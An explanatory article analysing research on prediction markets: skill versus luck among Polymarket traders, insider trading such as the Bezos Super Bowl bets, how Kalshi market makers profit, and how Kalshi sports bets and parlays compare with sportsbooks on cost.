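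About one in five losing accounts would have made a profit without the cost of taking other traders' offers, according to *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* (2026), a blog post about the paper of the same title. The researchers usually estimate that cost at half a cent per contract. If they did so here, these accounts lost less than half a cent per contract on average, so they were already close to breaking even.

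Posting offers doesn't guarantee a profit either. The biggest losers, like the biggest winners, tended to post offers, according to *Predictably Unprofitable* (Investments & Wealth Review, 2026), which is based on a discussion with three of the researchers. Someone who posts offers on a large scale can lose a lot when informed traders accept the badly priced ones.

Losing accounts also traded more often at extreme prices, below 10 cents or above 90. Such trades made up 56% of the total for the bottom 95% of users but 28% for the top 0.1% of earners, according to BeInCrypto's *100,000 Polymarket Accounts Booked Four-Figure Losses Since 2025, Bloomberg Finds*. The link weakened once the researchers accounted for other habits, such as how often people traded. Trading at extreme prices seems to be partly a sign of a losing style, although longshots in many subjects were also poor value in themselves.

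Della Vedova found that ordinary traders picked the winning outcome more often than the apparent bots, but still lost tens of millions of dollars. The bots were right 49.9% of the time and made $133 million, according to Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?*. This is possible because a correct pick earns less when the contract costs more. Someone who pays 95 cents for contracts that win 93% of the time is nearly always right but loses an average of 2 cents on each. Someone who pays 45 cents for contracts that win half the time gains an average of 5 cents.

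Della Vedova concludes that the bots profited from better execution rather than better information, because they bought earlier and at better prices. But buying before a price rises may itself require information. A program that reads a news report and buys before anyone else reacts is both fast and informed. Still, the results show that counting correct picks is a poor way to find skilled traders.

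Many of the largest winners made small profits on a huge number of trades. One user made $3 million from more than a million trades about the Oscars, an average of at most $3 per trade, according to the blockchain analysis firm TRM Labs, as quoted by Slashdot. Akey and colleagues think insider trading is unlikely to explain the largest winners' results.

An account's results in one month only modestly predicted its results in the next. Even that link may not reflect skill, because losing users may quit and winning users may trade more. The Washington Post reported that the most profitable users won too often for luck to be a likely explanation. The researchers were more cautious, saying that "we lack the tools typically used to assess performance in financial markets".

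### Separating skill from luck

Gómez-Cram and colleagues tried to solve this problem with a randomization test on 1.72 million Polymarket accounts. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (Nechepurenko, 2026) describes the test. For each account, the researchers kept the markets, prices, sizes and times of its trades the same, but chose at random whether it had bought or sold, switching all trades on one event together. The researchers repeated this 10,000 times and compared the account's actual profit with the profits from the randomized trades.

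Reversing a trade turns a gain into an equal loss. If 100 contracts bought at 20 cents win, the buyer makes $80 and the seller loses $80. The test therefore works like tossing a coin for each event to decide whether its result counts as a gain or a loss. If fewer than 5% of the random histories generated this way do at least as well as the real one, the account counts as skilled.

Here are three invented accounts that each bet on ten separate events at 50 cents:

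| Account | Result | Profit | Random histories that do as well | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Wins nine of ten $50 bets | $400 | 1.1% | Skilled |
| B | Wins seven of ten $50 bets | $200 | 17.2% | Lucky |
| C | Wins one $5,000 bet and four of nine $50 bets | $4,950 | 37.3% | Lucky |

Ranking accounts by profit would put Account C first by far, but nearly all of its profit came from one bet that a coin toss would have won half the time. On Polymarket, only 12% of the biggest winners beat the random benchmark, and about 60% of the lucky winners later lost money, according to The Jerusalem Post.

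The test divided the accounts as follows. A separate category covers market makers, whose main business is posting offers.

| Group | Share of accounts | Share of gains |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled winners | 3.14% | More than 30%, including market makers |
| Market makers | 0.1% | Included above |
| Lucky winners | 29.0% | 69% |
| Unlucky losers | 61.4% | None |
| Unskilled losers | 6.4% | None |

An account had to trade on at least ten events to count as skilled. The 54,477 skilled accounts are about 3% of all 1.72 million, so the percentages seem to include accounts that traded on too few events to qualify. Among accounts that traded on at least ten, the skilled share must be higher than 3.14%.

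Some of those who passed were probably lucky. With a 5% threshold, about 5% of accounts should pass even if nobody has any skill. If 400,000 accounts had traded on enough events, for example, luck alone would produce about 20,000 "skilled" ones.

Gómez-Cram and colleagues got better evidence by classifying accounts on some of their events and then testing them again on the rest. Of the accounts that passed the first test, 44% also passed the second, far more than the roughly 5% expected from luck. In published studies of mutual-fund managers, only about 10% of those rated skilled kept that rating.

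However, the researchers chose the events for the second test at random, not from a later period. A trader whose method worked for three months in 2024 could pass both tests even if it had stopped working by 2025. The 44% figure is therefore evidence that these accounts' profits were not just luck, but it doesn't show that 44% of skilled traders will stay skilled next year.

The test may also mistake a preference for safe bets for skill, although Nechepurenko calls it well calibrated. Someone who buys ten unrelated contracts at 95 cents, all correctly priced, has a 60% chance of winning all ten. If they do, only one in 1,024 random histories would do as well, so the test would label the account skilled even though its expected profit was zero. For the same reason, it would label someone who bought ten fairly priced longshots and lost them all unskilled. People with such habits could easily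 get the same label twice, which would raise the 44% figure.

The skilled accounts' trades predicted both the next change in price and the final outcome. Safe bets can't easily explain this, because the trades of someone who buys favorites at fair prices wouldn't predict price changes. This finding is the main reason to believe that many of these accounts had useful information. It is also the basis for the claim that they produced most of the price discovery, the process by which new information gets into the price.

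Nechepurenko points out that the test doesn't identify where that information came from. A skilled account might belong to someone with a good model of basketball players' statistics or someone with government secrets. The test also leaves out people who bet on only one or two events, including many suspected insiders.

*Whether Is Not When* (2026) looks for skill in a narrower setting, where Polymarket lists several contracts on the same event with different deadlines, as it often does. For example, it may list a ceasefire by the end of May and by the end of June. The study separately measures what accounts earned by predicting whether the event would happen and what they earned by predicting when. Among 13,241 accounts that had traded on at least five such sets of contracts, 7.8% had statistically significant profits from timing. After allowing for luck, the study estimates that 1.4% to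 3.8% had real timing skill. Almost no account seemed to have real skill at predicting whether the event would happen.

This study also tested more strictly whether the skill lasted, by comparing earlier contracts with later ones. Of the accounts that did significantly well at timing in the earlier half, 22.5% did so again in the later half, compared with 9.0% of other accounts. The skilled accounts were larger than average and posted offers for 62% of their volume, compared with 36% for others. But their trades added nothing to the accuracy of current prices. This conflicts with the broader claim by Gómez-Cram and colleagues, at least for this kind of market, and shows that an account can make money reliably without improving the forecast.

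### Do losing traders pay for accurate prices?

Gomez-Cram says an informed minority drives prediction markets, not the wisdom of crowds. He argues that the majority does most of the trading but doesn't improve accuracy, and that its losses "fund the informed minority".

The argument starts from the cost of information. Suppose a contract trades at 60 cents, and $1,000 of research would show that the true chance is 70%. Each contract bought at 60 cents earns an average of 10 cents, so the trader must buy at least 10,000 contracts near that price to recover the $1,000. The people who sell them lose an average of $1,000 in total. If only 2,000 contracts are available, the trader can expect to make just $200 and has no reason to do the research.

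The economist Fischer Black argued similarly in 1986 that a market needs "noise traders", who act on what they wrongly believe is information, because two people with the same information have little reason to trade with each other. *Price Formation in Field Prediction Markets* (2022) reports strong evidence for a related theory, the Kyle model, in which informed traders trade among uninformed ones and gradually move the price toward the right value.

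In theory, more noise traders could also push prices away from the right value. Brown and Yang discuss both possibilities. Their study of tennis betting supports the view that participation helps, since prices were less accurate when fewer people were betting, but it doesn't show how much anyone has to lose for a price to become accurate.

According to Gómez-Cram and colleagues' figures, only about 31 cents of every dollar lost on Polymarket went to skilled traders and market makers. The other 69 cents went to lucky winners. That money mostly moved between people whose results look like luck, which does little to reward research.

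That 31 cents probably underestimates what informed traders received. The "lucky" group includes everyone who made a profit on fewer than ten events, and the test can't detect a well-researched bet if it is much larger than the trader's other bets. Such a test could easily miss Théo, who made about $85 million on the 2024 election after paying for a private poll. Even so, not all of the losses contributed to a better forecast.

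The contrast with crowd wisdom is also overstated. If 54,477 accounts supply most of the information, they are still a crowd, and a much larger one than the 22 marginal traders that Forsythe and colleagues identified in Iowa. Different people may be informed about different subjects, such as tennis, Iranian politics or the weather in Chicago. If so, the market combines knowledge scattered among thousands of people, as Hayek's argument requires, even though most traders contribute none of it. In an obscure market, though, the informed minority might be one or two people, or nobody.

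Informed traders don't always need to trade against people who have misjudged the odds, because some people trade for insurance. A Bloomberg column republished by Advisor Perspectives (2026) gives the example of an Airbnb host who earns more if the city's team makes the playoffs and buys a contract that pays if it doesn't. An organization that wants a forecast could also subsidize an automated market maker or pay for a prediction poll. In the US intelligence tournament, team polls did at least as well as markets without anyone losing money.

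The same column calls the figures on losing accounts "accurate — and meaningless", because other markets have similar ones. In 2015, for example, 1.3% of daily fantasy sports players took 91% of the profits. The comparison is a fair reply to anyone who thinks widespread losses prove Polymarket is rigged, but the figures still matter to someone deciding whether to trade.

A person who loses $300 in a year has only weak evidence that their judgment is worse than the market's, though the column also argues that the loss has bought them this valuable knowledge. Someone whose judgment is exactly as good as the market's, and who makes 100 unrelated bets of $30 each at 50 cents, has about an 18% chance of losing $300 or more, even with no costs. They could learn more for free by writing down a probability for each event and comparing their Brier score with the market's.

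## Trading on inside information: the Bezos Super Bowl market

On 3 February 2026, five days before the Super Bowl, a Kalshi contract on whether Amazon founder Jeff Bezos would attend opened at 62 cents and briefly reached 95. Members of his stepson's fraternity at the University of Miami heard that Bezos wasn't going. They bought NO, and the tip spread to former members and at least one other campus. The price of YES fell from about 70 cents to less than 30. Bezos did not attend, and the contract settled at NO on 9 February.

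Bartlett and O'Hara (2026) write in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* that the stepson mentioned his family's plans at a fraternity event. Their source, The Wall Street Journal's *'Is This Insider Information?'* (2026), reports this less firmly. Two bettors named him as the original source of the information, but neither had heard it from him. He reportedly placed no trade.

Some of the bettors staked as much as $10,000, and their returns reached more than 30%. If they had bought NO at 30 cents, when YES was at 70, they would have more than tripled their money. A 30% return implies a price of about 77 cents for NO, so many of them may have bought after most of the fall in the price of YES.

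Their trades made the price a better forecast. Because Bezos didn't attend, a YES price of 70 cents has a Brier score of 0.49, while a YES price of 30 cents scores 0.09 (lower is better). But whenever a fraternity member bought NO at 30 cents, someone else was paying 70 cents for YES, and anyone who held that YES contract until the market settled lost everything they paid for it. People who bought YES later lost less than they would have without the tip, because the price had already fallen.

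A similar tip misled readers the same week. A rumor that the actor Mark Wahlberg would attend started in fraternities at Clemson University, where his daughter was a student. One student called the bet "literally free money" and claimed that the daughter had confirmed the rumor, but he later admitted that he didn't know her. The contract drew more than $24 million in trading, more than the contracts on the 32 other listed celebrities combined. YES traded near 77 cents until game day, when it fell toward zero. Until then, nobody could have told from the Bezos and Wahlberg prices which tip was true.

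### Adverse selection

Anyone can accept a maker's posted offer, including people who know its price is wrong. Those people are the most eager to accept it, so the maker trades with them more often than chance would suggest. Economists call this adverse selection.

Makers on a stock exchange buy at the bid and soon resell at the ask. The spread they earn from most customers covers the few cents they lose when an informed trader moves the price. Makers on prediction markets usually hold their contracts until payout, so they can lose far more on one informed trade. For example, a maker who sells YES at 50 cents to someone who knows the event will happen loses 50 cents per contract.

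Bartlett and O'Hara put the average distance between the trade price and the midpoint on Kalshi at about 3 cents. Over 100 trades of one contract each, a maker therefore earns about $3 from the spread. At a price of 50 cents, the maker loses 50 cents to each informed trader, so $3 covers losses to only six of them. If 20 of the 100 were informed, the maker would need to earn 10 cents on each trade, which requires a 20-cent spread.

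### How makers profit despite informed traders

To see how makers cope, Bartlett and O'Hara studied 41.6 million Kalshi trades from July 2021 to March 2026. They compared markets about one person or company, such as Tesla's deliveries or a celebrity's attendance, with markets about broad aggregates, such as inflation, share indexes and the price of Bitcoin. A few people may know in advance what Tesla will report, but nobody knows where a share index will close tomorrow.

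One-sided buying moved prices more in the markets about one person or company, and almost none of the movement later reversed. This suggests that more of the traders there were informed, though not necessarily insiders, because good research would have the same effect. Spreads were also wider, and takers traded about a cent further from the midpoint when the researchers used the freshest quotes.

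Yet makers earned more in these markets. They won on 63.4% of contracts, gaining an average of 16.34 cents when they won and losing 23.13 cents when they lost:

0.634 × 16.34 − 0.366 × 23.13 ≈ 10.36 − 8.47 = 1.89 cents

The paper gives 1.91 cents per contract, and rounding explains the difference. In the broad markets, makers won on 53.9% of contracts and earned 0.82 cents per contract. These figures exclude fees and apply only if makers held every contract to payout.

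As on Polymarket, a high win rate doesn't guarantee a profit. Given the gains and losses above, makers needed to win 58.6% of the time to break even. They won more often than that because takers paid too much for YES, a habit Becker had also found on Kalshi.

In the markets about one person or company, YES contracts priced in the forties (in cents) paid out only 37% of the time. On average, YES prices in these markets were 4.5 percentage points too high, compared with 0.2 points in the broad markets. Bartlett and O'Hara also cite a Journal analysis of more than 35,000 Kalshi markets on whether someone would say a particular word, where YES contracts at 50 cents paid out about 40% of the time.

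The next table shows where makers' profits in the markets about one person or company came from, in millions of dollars.

| What the taker bought | Market settled NO | Market settled YES | Makers' total |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | +18.22 | −8.31 | +9.91 |
| NO | −11.97 | +6.65 | −5.32 |
| Both | +6.25 | −1.66 | +4.59 |

Takers who bought YES lost $9.91 million overall. About 54% of that, $5.32 million, went to takers who bought NO, and makers kept the other 46%. The overpayment for YES therefore covers makers' losses to informed traders, so makers can keep posting offers without a 20-cent spread.

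The table can't show how much of the money went to insiders. The NO buyers who profited include people who noticed that YES was too expensive and people who were lucky. Some insiders also bought YES on events they knew would happen.

The Bezos market followed the same pattern on a small scale. Takers bought 518,000 YES contracts at an average of 19 cents and lost about $98,000. Makers kept $29,274 of that, so about $69,000 went to takers who bought NO. Makers lost money on the early informed trades but earned more than that from later YES buyers. In the Wahlberg market, where the tip was false, makers earned $1.18 million.

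This subsidy can fail, as it did in January 2026 on a Kalshi contract about whether Netflix would say "Warner Bros" during its earnings interview. Three minutes in, an executive said "Warner Brothers" and the price of YES rose sharply. But the rules required the exact phrase, and traders who knew this bought NO over the next 40 minutes, pushing YES from about 90 cents to below 40. Makers lost $85,407 during the interview. The traders who bought NO were informed but not insiders, since anyone could have heard the interview and read the rules.

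If YES is so overpriced, a trader could try selling it in every market about one person or company. That would have earned more than twice as much as trading both sides, but the results would have varied more than three times as much from market to market. The worst fifth of results all came from markets that settled YES, where some buyers may have been insiders who knew the event would happen. Makers who also bid for YES partly offset those losses by buying YES contracts cheaply from people who wrongly expected NO.

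Ordinary traders who post offers face the same danger. Bartlett and O'Hara divided trading at prices between 30 and 70 cents into blocks of $500. In markets about one person or company, traders who posted offers gained an average of $41 per block when recent trading had been fairly balanced, but lost $12 when it had been most one-sided. If trading in such a market suddenly becomes one-sided, that is a good reason to cancel an open offer.

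### How much insiders take overall

The largest estimate of suspicious profits comes from Mitts and Ofir (2026). According to Bartlett and O'Hara, Mitts and Ofir screened more than 210,000 suspicious wallet-market pairs and estimated about $143 million in anomalous profit, or roughly $680 per pair on average.

The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) counts $54.4 billion wagered in all the Polymarket markets that had settled by mid-March 2026. If the $143 million in suspicious profits came from roughly the same trading, it amounts to about 26 cents per $100 wagered, which is less than most takers lose to the spread alone. By the Washington Post's figures, though, it is at least 12% of the profits that winning accounts made.

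A screen for unusual profits can't show what the trader knew. It may flag lucky or well-researched bets, and miss insiders who bet small amounts or split their money among many wallets. The $143 million figure could therefore be too high or too low.

The Anti-Corruption Data Collective instead looked for types of market where unlikely bets won too often. It counted a bet as a longshot if one wallet spent at least $2,500 within an hour at an average price of 35 cents or less, a much looser cutoff than the usual 10 cents. Of 66,425 such bets, 14% won, but the rate was 25% in political markets and 52% in those on military and defense matters.

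At fair prices, no more than 35% of these bets should win on average, so 52% is suspicious. But one surprise airstrike can make many bets win at once. Some winners may have reacted to public reports before the price adjusted, and others may have copied a suspected insider's public trades. The collective accepts that a high win rate doesn't prove insider trading, and notes that longshot bets on Trump also did unusually well in 2024.

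Military markets accounted for only about 3.5% of the money wagered on Polymarket, so a serious problem there could have little effect on the average trader. Contracts on exact dates are especially attractive to insiders. In a sample of markets on Israeli attacks on Yemen, a YES share averaged 10 cents when the contract named a single day and 43 cents when it covered more than a week. At those prices, a winning $1,000 bet would make a profit of $9,000 on the single-day contract and about $1,325 on the longer one.

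Akey and colleagues concluded that insiders probably don't explain the largest winners on Polymarket. This is compatible with the other two findings, because an insider may know only one valuable fact, and someone who makes $20,000 from a single tip can easily rank below the top accounts by total profit. Together, the evidence suggests that insiders cost the average trader less than ordinary trading costs do, but that they can be a serious danger in markets where a few people know or decide the outcome.

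Prosecutors have brought criminal charges in two such cases. Gannon Van Dyke, a US soldier, is accused of staking $33,934 and making $409,881 by betting on the removal of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid that Van Dyke had helped to plan; he has pleaded not guilty, and jury selection in his trial began on 7 December 2026 (ABC News' *Jury selection starts in trial of soldier who placed Polymarket bets* (2026)). Michele Spagnuolo, a Google engineer accused of making more than $1.2 million from bets that included one on who would be the year's most-searched person, asked a court on 2 September 2026 to dismiss the charges, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026).

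### Should exchanges tolerate insiders?

The argument for letting insiders trade is that their knowledge would make the price more accurate. Popular Information's *Bad Bunny’s dancers, Kalshi, and the insider trading problem* reports that Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, suggested it would be "fair game" for the singer Bad Bunny to reveal a song from his Super Bowl show in advance to people betting on it. Kalshi later told the publication that disclosing information despite a legal duty to keep it secret can be insider trading.

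The trading records give some support to the claim about accuracy. In markets about one person or company, after very one-sided trading at prices between 30 and 70 cents, the event happened 35.9% of the time when traders had been buying YES and 22.0% when they had been buying NO. The direction of trading was therefore informative. But even after heavy buying of YES, the event usually didn't happen, so a rush of buyers doesn't show that somebody knows the outcome.

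Readers also benefit only if the price moves early enough for them to use it. The collective found that in military markets, winning longshot bets became more common just before the market closed. In the Maduro case, if Van Dyke held his contracts to payout, the alleged stake and profit imply that he paid an average of about 8 cents per contract. Readers got little warning from the price even while someone who had allegedly helped to plan the raid was buying. A clearer warning might have been worse, since it could have alerted the people the soldiers were about to raid.

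Some insiders can also change the outcome. If Bezos had planned to attend, he could have bought NO and stayed home. The price would have moved toward the right answer, but only because he had changed his plans to profit from the bet. Politicians and officials can do the same with more serious decisions.

Economists usually also object that insiders drive makers away, which makes trading more expensive for everyone. Bartlett and O'Hara conclude that this objection is weaker for prediction markets than for shares, because makers' profits on Kalshi stayed at 1 to 3 cents per contract as trading in markets about one person or company grew. However, they find it "hard to reconcile with a well-functioning market" that people who overpay for YES fund insiders' profits. Makers might also leave if those people stopped overpaying.

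A ban on all trading with nonpublic information could discourage useful research, such as the private poll that Théo commissioned in 2024. US law therefore generally punishes insider trading only when someone breaches a duty to the source of the information. Under that rule, Bezos could trade on his own plans or share them, so the fraternity's bets may have been legal. Kalshi's rules are stricter and ban trading by anyone with access to nonpublic information about a contract's subject. In March 2026 Kalshi was investigating the Bezos and Wahlberg bets, according to The Wall Street Journal.

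Bartlett and O'Hara don't choose between these rules, but they point to a narrower one, modeled on US law for company takeovers. It would ban trading on information obtained from the person or company the contract is about, even if no one had a duty to keep it secret. The ban would cover a tip from the Bezos family but still let people profit from their own research.

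## Sports bets on Kalshi compared with sportsbooks

NPR's *Kalshi says it's not a sportsbook even as World Cup bets surge* (2026) reports that most bets on Kalshi are on sports and that one of the company's online ads was captioned "Life after switching from predatory sportsbooks to using Kalshi." A sportsbook sets the odds and takes the other side of its customers' bets. Kalshi charges fees instead, which could make it cheaper for an ordinary bettor.

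### An even-chance bet

US sportsbooks usually require a $110 stake to win $100 on an even-chance bet. Someone who wins one such bet and loses another is $10 behind after staking $220, a loss of 4.5%. The table compares this with buying 100 Kalshi contracts on the same outcome, including the standard taker fee of $1.75.

| Bet | Total cost | Returned if it wins | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sportsbook, standard odds | $110 | $210 | 4.5% |
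| Kalshi at 50 cents | $51.75 | $100 | 3.4% |
| Kalshi at 51 cents | $52.75 | $100 | 5.2% |

Kalshi is cheaper only if the buyer pays less than about 0.6 cents above the fair price. If the best bid is 50 cents, the best ask is 51 and the fair price is midway between them, someone who buys at the ask loses 4.3% on average, slightly less than at the sportsbook. With a two-cent spread, the buyer loses more than at the sportsbook.

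A trader who posts a bid for 100 contracts at 50 cents each pays a fee of at most 44 cents when it is filled, for an average loss of 0.9% of the $50 stake, not counting any losses to better-informed traders.

These calculations assume that the price on the screen is about right. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026) checked this with 23 million Kalshi trades on the winners of professional basketball, baseball and hockey games. Prices were well calibrated between half an hour and four hours before the end of a game. In the last ten minutes, though, hockey contracts priced between 10 and 40 cents almost never won.

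The leading team's contracts won more often than their prices implied. Moshrefi suggests that people holding losing contracts overpay for the other side to limit their losses, but that would make the leading team's contracts too expensive. The way the study measures time may explain more of the pattern. A hockey team that is a goal down with five minutes left must tie the game before it can win, and a game tied at the end of regulation goes to overtime. Trades made just before a successful comeback therefore often fall outside the last ten minutes, so the trades that remain come mostly from games in which the comeback failed. A trader can't know in advance whether a comeback will fail, so the result is poor evidence that backing the leader late is profitable.

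### Half a billion dollars of losses

Takers on Kalshi lost $583.5 million from its launch in July 2021 to 15 May 2026, according to the Roosevelt Institute's *Since Kalshi’s Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* (2026). The institute, a think tank that argues for regulating these markets, analyzed more than 400 million trades with over $32 billion in volume. Sports contracts accounted for $371.6 million of the losses, or 64%. A separate category, mostly parlays, added more than $100 million, and nearly all of those are sports bets too. In a sample of 135,426 open parlays, 99.89% of the individual outcomes, or legs, were on sports, according to Predicted's *How Big Is Kalshi's Combo Parlay Market Really*.

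The institute treats takers as ordinary users, but professionals also accept offers. Their winnings reduce the total, so ordinary takers may have lost more than $583.5 million. The estimate also leaves out whatever ordinary users won or lost by posting offers, which they can do on most contracts.

The institute also found that 63.2% of takers' revenue went to the 6.3% of orders worth at least $200. As on Polymarket, larger stakes could explain this even if the people placing those orders had no skill.

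The loss is about 1.8% of the $32 billion, compared with a sportsbook's 4.5%, but it may not include fees. The institute doesn't say whether it counted them, and newer figures suggest that it did not. O'Boyle (2026) reports in *Kalshi Makes $430 Million In Fees During World Cup* that takers lost $288 million before fees and more than $600 million after them during the 2026 soccer World Cup. Their stakes averaged more than $400 million. If that is a daily average, as it appears to be, they staked about $16 billion over the 39 days and lost about 1.8% of it before fees and nearly 4% after them.

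Dividing the World Cup loss by Kalshi's reported volume of $53.53 billion gives a much smaller figure, 1.1%, because that volume is notional, meaning it counts the full payout of each bet rather than the stake. In an example from Next Event Horizon's *Kalshi Posts Second-Biggest Day Ever*, a $1 bet to win $99 adds $100 to volume, so someone who loses 20 cents per dollar staked on such bets loses only 0.2% of volume. A fair comparison with a sportsbook would divide the loss by the money bettors staked.

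Sportsbooks kept 9.7% of stakes over the previous year, according to the investment bank Citizens. That is more than double the World Cup estimate for Kalshi, but parlays raise the sportsbook figure considerably. Citizens estimated that sportsbooks kept 5% of stakes on single-game bets and 18% on parlays.

### How a parlay multiplies the cost

Kalshi introduced parlays in September 2025. A customer chooses the legs, and professional trading firms quote a price for the whole bet. The customer can accept or decline the price but can't post a rival offer. One parlay that Kalshi suggested to customers had 18 legs and would have turned $1 into $185, according to Sports Illustrated's *Who Is Really Winning on Kalshi Parlays According to the Data* (2026). A few thousand people lost a total of $48,000 on it.

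At a sportsbook, the bettor pays the bookmaker's margin on every leg of a parlay. A winning $1 bet at standard odds returns about $1.91. These returns multiply in a parlay, so a $1 parlay of four such bets returns about $13.28 if all four win. If each bet has an even chance, all four win one time in 16, and a fair parlay would return $16. The average loss is therefore 17% on the parlay, compared with 4.5% on a single bet.

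Kalshi charges its fee once on the whole parlay, but the firm quoting the price can add a markup. To measure that markup, Moshrefi compared the prices of 12,639 parlay trades with the product of their legs' prices. Each parlay's legs came from separate games, so one result shouldn't affect another. The typical price matched that product for parlays of two to four legs, but was 7% higher with eight legs and 22% higher with ten.

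The next table combines these markups with Kalshi's standard taker fee. It assumes that every leg has an even chance and that the individual Kalshi prices are right.

| Legs | Average loss at a sportsbook | Average loss on Kalshi |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.9% | 4.1% |
| 4 | 17.0% | 6.1% |
| 8 | 31.1% | 12.6% |
| 10 | 37.2% | 23.4% |

Kalshi looks cheaper for parlays of every length, though the markup estimates for the longest ones are based on relatively few trades. Moshrefi summarizes the pattern as a markup of about 3% per leg, which compounds to about 27% over eight legs. That overstates the markup on most parlays, since those with five or fewer legs were priced barely above the product of their legs' prices.

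Parlay buyers did worse than these prices suggest. Parlays priced at 30 cents won only about 24% of the time, so buyers lost an average of 20% before fees. Moshrefi attributes this to the markup, but the markup was close to zero on short parlays, and a 30-cent parlay usually has only a few legs. Buyers may have favored teams whose individual contracts were overpriced. They may also have been unlucky, because the trades cover only 15 days and thousands of parlays can lose when one popular team does.

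The firms quoting the prices also have costs. A firm that sells a 5-cent parlay must put up the other 95 cents, and it may lose money to customers who know something it doesn't. Quantcha's *Of Course Parlay Traders Are Getting Destroyed* argues that the markup buyers pay may be compensation for these costs.

### What parlay buyers lost

The sports-business publication Sportico found that takers lost $117 million on Kalshi parlays from January to April 2026. Predicted's *Do Parlays Pay the Bills* (2026) reports that about $82 million of that went to makers and $35 million to Kalshi in fees. Takers had staked around $800 million, so they lost nearly 15 cents per dollar. Sportsbooks often keep 18 cents or more of each dollar bet on parlays.

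Sports Illustrated describes parlay takers as a "near-perfect stand-in" for ordinary users because only professionals can make the offers, but takers can bet either for or against a parlay. The trade publication Gambling Insider analyzed the two kinds of bet separately, according to ON360's *Kalshi Parlay Bettors Losing Far More Than Headline $294M Figure Suggests* (2026), an article produced with AI assistance. The figures cover parlays settled between 14 and 27 July and exclude fees.

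| Takers' side | Staked | Result | Result per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES, the parlay wins | $226 million | −$79 million | −35 cents |
| NO, the parlay fails | $204 million | +$43 million | +21 cents |
| Both | $430 million | −$36 million | −8.4 cents |

Parlay buyers lost about four times as much per dollar as takers overall, so Sportico's figure of 15 cents may understate what ordinary parlay buyers lost if many takers earlier in the year were also betting on NO.

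But one soccer match, the World Cup final, strongly affected this comparison. Buyers lost 86 cents per dollar on the final and 16.6 cents per dollar on the other 13 days. Those rates imply that the final caused about $51 million of their $79 million loss. The 16.6-cent figure is a better guide to an ordinary day, though two weeks is a short period.

ON360 reports that, before fees, parlay buyers lost at least as much as the 19 to 21 cents per dollar that sportsbooks keep in New Jersey and Maryland. Excluding the final, their losses were slightly below that range. Kalshi's standard fee would raise a 16.6% loss to about 21% on a 10-cent parlay, so buyers seem to have done about as badly as at a sportsbook, despite the low markups in Moshrefi's data.

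A later estimate covers a longer period but doesn't separate buyers from people betting on NO. EconoTimes' *Kalshi Parlay Fees Estimated at $400 Million, Net Losses About $609 Million* (2026) puts total parlay stakes at about $7.1 billion since September 2025. Together, the estimated $400 million in fees and $609 million in net losses come to about 14% of stakes, close to Sportico's earlier figure. The article doesn't name the source of its estimates.

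### What individual customers lost

Trading totals can't show how a typical customer did, because Kalshi doesn't publish which trades belong to the same person. To estimate this, Citizens used data from Juice Reel, an app that people link to their betting accounts to track their results. From July 2025 to mid-March 2026, the median user lost 8% on prediction markets and 5% at sportsbooks (Chepkova, 2026, *Only $500K+ Traders Make Money on Prediction Markets, Report Finds*).

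In Hello Rookie's *Prediction Market Users Are Losing More Money Than Sports Bettors*, the only prediction-market group with a positive median return, at 2.6%, was the one that had traded more than $500,000. The smallest prediction-market accounts lost 26.8%, slightly less than the 29.3% lost by the smallest sportsbook accounts, so the data don't show that prediction markets were worse for customers of every size.

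Citizens also found that people who used both had a median gain of 1% at sportsbooks and a median loss of 6% on prediction markets. Since these are the same people, the difference can't be due to prediction markets attracting worse bettors. But they may have made different kinds of bets in the two places, such as single-game bets at a sportsbook and parlays on Kalshi. They were also unusual, because bettors overall lose money at sportsbooks.

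In a later note, Citizens found that parlay users lost 18% on prediction markets and 12% at sportsbooks. O'Boyle (2026), in *Prediction Market Parlays Have Lower Margins Than Sportsbooks*, explains that these are percentages of a customer's bankroll, the money they had available for betting, rather than of the total they staked. The higher loss on prediction markets therefore doesn't necessarily conflict with the lower cost of Kalshi's parlays.

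Suppose two people each start with $100. One bets a total of $65 on sportsbook parlays, which cost 18.5% of the stake on average, and loses $12. The other bets a total of $138 on Kalshi parlays, which cost 13%, and loses $18. The second person loses more, despite the better price, because they bet more. Citizens' data fit this explanation, since the average parlay stake was $66 on prediction markets and $34 at sportsbooks.

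The Citizens figures may not all use the same measure. Rude Vulture's *Analyst Finds Kalshi Users Lose Money Faster Than Gamblers* reports that an earlier note measured losses as a share of the money wagered. In that note, the median prediction market user lost about 7% in the first 90 days, compared with about 1% elsewhere. Without the definitions, comparing these medians directly with the average cost of a bet could be misleading.

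Kalshi called the data behind the earlier note wrong and accused Juice Reel of extortion, a claim the startup's founder called a "complete fabrication" (Bloomberg's *Kalshi Claims ‘Extortion,’ Then Recants in Feud Over User Losses* (2026)). Kalshi soon withdrew the accusation but continued to dispute the numbers, arguing that academic research puts sports gamblers' losses at about 7.5% of each dollar wagered. That is compatible with a median loss of 1%, because a minority who lose heavily can raise the average loss per dollar without changing the median.

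After the parlay note in May, a Kalshi spokesperson objected that "outcomes look worse if you don't count winners". Leaving out professional traders does make the combined result look worse, but it has little effect on the median if there are only a few of them. Their profits also don't reduce an ordinary customer's losses.

The stronger objection is that Juice Reel's users chose to install a tracking app and may not resemble Kalshi's other customers. Rude Vulture reports that they tend to be fairly experienced gamblers. The findings are useful evidence that lower prices don't guarantee smaller losses, but the three-percentage-point gap could be quite different among all customers.

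Citizens also found that customers got the best price on Kalshi during the first four days of the 2026 March Madness college basketball tournament, according to InGame. This is compatible with the losses in its other notes if Kalshi customers bet more, chose worse bets or paid poor prices at other times.

### Losing users, losses per dollar and total losses

Among all Kalshi users, there were 2.9 unprofitable ones for every profitable one in April 2026, a company spokesperson told The Wall Street Journal, as reported in Hello Rookie's *WSJ Investigation*. That means about 74% of those users lost money. The figure doesn't show whether they would have done better at a sportsbook.

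Three invented betting sites show why the answer depends on the measure. Each has 1,000 customers.

| Site | Each customer's bets | Loss per dollar | Customers who lose | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Forty $50 bets at even chances | 3% | 56% | $60,000 |
| B | One $50 bet at an even chance | 10% | 50% | $5,000 |
| C | One $50 bet with a 10% chance | 5% | 90% | $2,500 |

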